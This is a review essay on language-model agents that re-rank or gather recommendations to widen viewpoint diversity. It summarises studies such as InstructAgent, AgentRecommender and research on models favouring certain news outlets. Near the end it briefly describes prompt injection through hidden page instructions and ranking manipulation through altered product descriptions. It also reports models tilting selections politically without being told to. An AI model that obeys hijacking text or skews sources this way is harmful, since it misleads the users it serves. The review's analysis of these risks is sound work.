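GPT-4o-mini's labels for conspiratorial and extreme videos were only moderately reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 62% of its flags. People found the task hard too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.44 before they discussed their differences, and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with their final labels was 0.41. Some of the videos counted as problematic were therefore probably strongly worded political opinions, and ranking those lower would reduce viewpoint diversity.

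The other two models demoted these videos more strongly than GPT-4o-mini did, so the result wasn't just one model reproducing its own labels. But all three could tend to treat blunt or unusual opinions as extreme.

The results also depend on which videos YouTube had already suggested. If only one of a viewer's 30 suggestions came from the other side, no prompt could put two in the top ten, but an agent that fetched its own videos could.

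## Personal agents between the user and the platform

In the YouTube study, the researchers wrote the language model's instructions. Several computer scientists would prefer to let users write their own, by giving each user a personal agent. The agent, a program built on a language model, would receive the platform's recommendations, compare them with what the user has asked for, and select which ones to show. It could run in the browser, like the extension that moved hostile posts down on X, and could also search the web or open pages.

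A user could ask a personal agent for opposing views on every issue, but so far researchers have mostly tested these agents on books, films and shopping.

### A re-ranker that takes requests

In *InstructAgent*, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that they originally called iAgent. The user types a request, such as "a mystery set somewhere cold, without much gore". The agent then works in three steps:

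- A language model writes down background knowledge that bears on the request and decides whether to look anything up with outside tools.
- The model reads this knowledge, the user's history and a description of each item, and puts the platform's list in a new order.
- A check compares the new list with the original. If the model has dropped or invented an item, it has to try again. This made such errors at least 20 times rarer.

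A second version adds a memory. To build it, the agent compares two items, one the user chose in the past and one picked at random, and predicts which one the user chose. It then receives the right answer, along with any review the user wrote, and revises a written profile of the user. When a new request arrives, the agent uses the relevant parts of the profile and history. The profile draws only on that person's data, so a site's heaviest users can't influence it.

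No existing dataset contained requests like these, so Xu and colleagues made one from reviews by nearly 28,000 users of Amazon, Goodreads and Yelp. GPT-4o-mini turned each review into a request that the user might have made beforehand. The agent then ranked ten items, one that the user had chosen and nine picked at random. The table shows how often each method ranked the chosen item first, which random guessing would do 10% of the time.

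| | Amazon books | Amazon films and TV | Goodreads | Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard recommender that ignores the request (SASRec) | 11.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% | 12.6% |
| Best earlier method | 30.7% | 35.0% | 21.6% | 33.1% |
| InstructAgent | 31.9% | 38.2% | 23.6% | 37.4% |
| InstructAgent with memory | 35.1% | 46.4% | 31.0% | 39.2% |

The memory version came first on all four datasets, but the test favours any method that uses the request, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each request from a review of the right answer. Xu and colleagues removed the requests that gave the answer away most clearly, but the rest could still contain hints that a real user, who hasn't read the book, couldn't give. The nine random alternatives are also easier to rule out than the items on a real platform's list, which would all be close to the user's tastes.

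### Planted advertisements as a test for echo chambers

Xu and colleagues also report that their agent reduces echo chambers, in which a recommender keeps reinforcing people's interests or beliefs by showing them similar items. Neither of their two measures of this effect involved viewpoints.

The first test was to plant "advertisements" in the lists, which were items of a different kind, such as a film in a list of books. The agent scored well if it moved them down. By one version of this score, the memory agent filtered out 77% of the planted items on Amazon books, compared with 70% for the best rival, and 88% on Yelp, compared with 76%.

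That could protect people from irrelevant advertising, but it has little to do with escaping an echo chamber. The film was the least familiar item on the list, and removing it made the list less varied. An agent that hid everything unexpected, including every article from the other side, would score very well on this test.

The second measure adjusts the accuracy scores for each item's popularity, to check that the agent doesn't just recommend popular ones. The adjustment barely changed the comparison. On Amazon books, every method's adjusted score was about 1.2 times its ordinary score, so the memory agent seems to have won because it was more accurate, not because it favoured less popular books.

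The study had no live users, so it provides no evidence about satisfaction or about what people would have opened.

### What re-ranking can't reach

InstructAgent returns every item it receives, and its final check enforces this. A user who reads the whole list therefore sees the same items the platform chose, in a different order.

A layer that picks a few items from a longer list can only choose from what the list contains. Suppose 5% of the articles that a platform might recommend to someone oppose that person's views. If the platform drew its list at random, a list of ten would have no opposing article 60% of the time, and a list of 30 would have none 21% of the time. A recommender that favours the reader's own side would leave out opposing articles more often. The platform could provide a longer list, but a user usually can't make it do so.

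### Opening more pages

In *AgentRecommender*, Sato (2026) gets around this limit by having the agent collect more candidates. The method works on sites such as Amazon or YouTube, where each item's page recommends related items. When the user opens a page, the agent reads the ten recommendations there and picks the one most likely to lead to the kinds of items the list lacks. If the user wants a mix of genres and the list is nearly all action films, the agent might pick a horror film. It opens that film's page in the background and adds the recommendations there to the list. After doing this eight times, it has up to 90 titles and chooses the best ten.

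The language model receives only the items' names and has to infer everything else about them from its training or by searching. Earlier tools of this kind needed someone to label every item first.

Sato tested the method on existing datasets about films, musicians and household products, using 100 users from each and a simple recommender in place of the platform. "Old" films were those from 1989 or earlier, and Sato removed the release years from the titles. "Cheap" products cost less than $19.99.

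| | Platform's list | Same list, re-ranked by iAgent | AgentRecommender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists with five old and five new films | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Genres among ten films | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Genres among ten musicians | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Lists with five cheap and five expensive products | 16% | 16% | 64% |

The first two columns had to be identical because the re-ranker returned the same ten items it received, so it could not change how many were old. A fairer comparison would use a layer that picks ten items from 50, as the BookCrossing layer did, but Sato didn't test one.

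The main drawback is extra traffic. Each page the user opens leads to eight more requests to the platform and nine calls to the language model, so someone who opens 20 pages a day would generate 160 extra requests. A single extra page was enough to clearly beat the platform's list in all four tests. More pages generally helped, except with household products, where success levelled off at around 60% because it is hard to guess a product's price from its name.

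To avoid the extra requests, Sato suggests saving the recommendations that appear during ordinary browsing and searching those. This would probably work less well for viewpoints, because if someone reads only one side's articles, the saved recommendations would mostly be those shown beside these articles, which may include little from the other side.

Sato mentions political leaning as something a user could choose to balance, but didn't test it. An article's position may be as hard to infer from its headline as a product's price is from its name, and Lee and colleagues' models often misjudged positions even with the full text.

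The tests also didn't measure whether the new lists were relevant or users liked them. Variety alone doesn't show that a list is good, since ten films picked at random would also cover many genres. Sato expects items to stay relevant because the agent reaches them in a few steps from the original page, and suggests adding relevance to the instructions.

### What people thought of the agents' choices

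Several small studies have shown real people what an agent chose or wrote. None of them measured viewpoint diversity.

In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had an agent search YouTube on behalf of 15 people. Half of its suggestions matched what they already watched, and the other half were guesses at interests they hadn't shown on YouTube. Participants said whether they would want to watch each video, without knowing what data the agent had used.

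| | Familiar interests | New interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent had YouTube history only | 61.5% wanted | 45.3% wanted |
| Agent also had Google, Amazon and Twitter data | 64.6% wanted | 58.3% wanted |

People wanted fewer of the exploratory videos than of the others, but the gap shrank from 16 points to 6 when the agent had more information about the user. This suggests that adding variety leads to fewer unwanted videos when the agent can predict which unfamiliar things a person will like. The results don't include YouTube's own recommendations, so they can't show whether the agent did better than the platform.

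In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) let 15 Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, build their own feeds in plain language. A language model turned each description into a list of sources and rules that the user could edit, then scored posts against the rules. People used their feeds for a median of 11 days. In interviews, they said the feeds helped them find new content, avoid irrelevant or toxic posts and feel more in control. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some found it a strain. The study drew on interviews and usage logs, and did not compare people's satisfaction with these feeds and their usual ones.

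The largest of these studies, *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents can persuade people to try something different. Each of 100 participants saw a fixed list of 12 films, half from genres they liked and half from genres they hadn't chosen. For one group, a single agent resembling the user explained the films. For the other, three agents explained them, each resembling the user in only one respect: age and gender, taste in films, or personality.

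| | One agent | Three agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived novelty | 3.72 | 4.09 |
| Perceived accuracy | 3.83 | 3.96 |
| Perceived diversity | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Average rating of chosen films (1 to 5 stars) | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| Spread of genres in chosen films | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Zhou and colleagues report that three agents increased novelty and the spread of genres, with no significant change in the other measures. The novelty result is weaker than it looks, because a simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.08, just short of significance. The paper's larger effect comes from a regression that seems to estimate it for an age group younger than any in the study.

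The spread of genres also needs careful interpretation, because it describes the choices of the whole group. When the researchers looked at each person's choices separately, they found no significant difference in variety. A group's choices can cover more genres even if no one's own choices are varied, for example when one person picks only comedies and another picks only horror films.

The star ratings are this study's closest measure of satisfaction, but they covered only films that people had put on their watchlists, so they don't show what people thought of the other films.

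Using several agents to choose items, and not just explain them, may not be worth the expense for most people. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) compared several agents with a single language model call on Amazon data. The single call gave the best value on typical samples, and extra agents helped mainly when a person's history was very varied.

### The argument for user-side agents

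Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for such agents in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*. A conventional recommender learns what an article is like from how large numbers of people react to it, so it needs to track people constantly. This gives the biggest platforms an advantage. It also relies on clicks, which people may regret.

A personal agent built on a language model can read an article along with the user's description of what they value. It doesn't need a record of other users' behaviour, so a small company, or eventually a person with a good laptop, could run one. Users could ask the agent why they saw something and correct it. The agent could also collect material from many sites, so its candidates wouldn't depend on one platform's choices.

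Lazar and colleagues think the agent should keep a record of the user's past feed, including how varied its topics were. This would help balance viewpoints, because the agent could spread them over a week instead of having to fit every side into each list.

Yuan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Recommender Systems Should Move Beyond Platform-Centric Ranking toward Personal Agent-Mediated Recommendation*, want agents to do more than reorder a platform's list the way iAgent does. In their example, a user wants a quiet vegetarian dinner in Tokyo. The agent might ask a booking site only about free tables and a local friend only about the atmosphere, so that neither learns more about the user than necessary. It would keep track of who said what and point out when sources disagree. On a political question, the agent could show readers where two newspapers differ instead of blending their accounts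 into one answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested part of this on 200 simulated restaurant searches. Ranking by the platform's data alone put the right restaurant in the top three 23% of the time. Using a language model with the same data raised this to 67.5%, and adding selected outside sources raised it to 74%. Most of the gain therefore came from the language model. The outside sources added only 13 successes, and Yuan and colleagues warn against treating small differences like this as statistically reliable. Each search used a fixed list of ten restaurants, so the agent couldn't add others, and no real users took part.

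### Asking for more of the same

A personal agent could narrow what someone reads if they ask it to. Lazar and colleagues consider this fear exaggerated, arguing that people can already read only their own side and most don't. Users can also tell an agent to look for variety.

This may be true of most people, but an agent would make it much easier to avoid the other side. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from users' stated preferences probably favored the users' own side. People with one-sided news diets also seem unlikely to ask an agent for variety, since they showed the least interest in diverse recommendations in the survey Bruns describes.

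People who don't ask for anything in particular may also get a narrower feed, because a language model can favour the user's political side without being told to, as happened with YouTube's suggestions. An agent that included some opposing articles by default could broaden what people read, as long as they didn't switch that setting off. But the company that set the default would then be deciding how much disagreement people see, which is the kind of power these agents are supposed to take away from platforms.

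### The agent's own preferences

An agent may also favour certain publishers without being told to. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on news stories about 3,855 events. For each event, the model had to pick one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet.

Most of the models preferred the left-leaning and centrist outlets, though the smallest ones chose fairly evenly. The outlet's name had a large effect. The models chose right-leaning stories more often when those stories were relabeled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to be biased did little to reduce the tilt and sometimes made it stronger.

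Instructions can still help. In a second test, Khan and colleagues asked a model to choose between sellers on Amazon. When they told it to focus on price, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48%. "Include one article from each side" is similarly specific, so it may work better than "don't be biased", but the researchers didn't test it. The models they used date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

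In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in agents that search for things like products, hotels and research papers. When the item from a preferred source met one requirement fewer than the item from a disfavoured source, the agents still chose the worse item about two thirds of the time. Hiding the source weakened the preference, and so did supplying missing information or using a prompt that countered the model's preconceptions about the source.

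A news agent could likewise choose articles without seeing the publishers' names. That would remove only part of the tilt, because Khan and colleagues found that the models' preferences for outlets added to an existing tilt against right-leaning stories. Publishers' names also help indicate reliability, so an agent that ignored them might choose worse journalism.

### Who controls the agent

Platforms have little reason to welcome a program that overrides their recommendations. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls such programs "Attention Guardians" and expects the major platforms to stop them from browsing on users' behalf. AgentRecommender would be especially vulnerable to being blocked, since it loads nine pages each time its user opens one. Agents are more likely to work on open networks such as Bluesky, which is one reason El Malki and colleagues built their system there. Lazar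 and colleagues hope that regulators will force other platforms to open up.

An agent that reads pages from across the web is also open to manipulation. A page can contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent, and Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that no current language model is immune to this. Yuan and colleagues cite research in which small, plausible changes to a product's description moved it up a language model's ranking. Publishers could learn to write articles that agents wrongly classify as balanced or as the missing side of a debate.

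Privacy is another problem. The agent that made the best YouTube suggestions for Wang and colleagues' 15 participants had access to their searches, purchases and tweets as well as their viewing history. The data stayed on participants' own computers, and the agent used versions with identifying details removed or obscured. Even so, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a cloud service could let one AI company see more of a person's life than any platform does now. They expect people to eventually run capable models on their own devices, which would also remove the charge for each request.

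Yuan and colleagues add that an agent can appear to work for the user while the company that hosts it, updates it or earns money from its choices still controls which sources it consults. They want users to be able to inspect their agent's rules, cancel them and take them to another provider. Someone who had asked for opposing views on every issue could then switch companies without losing that setting.
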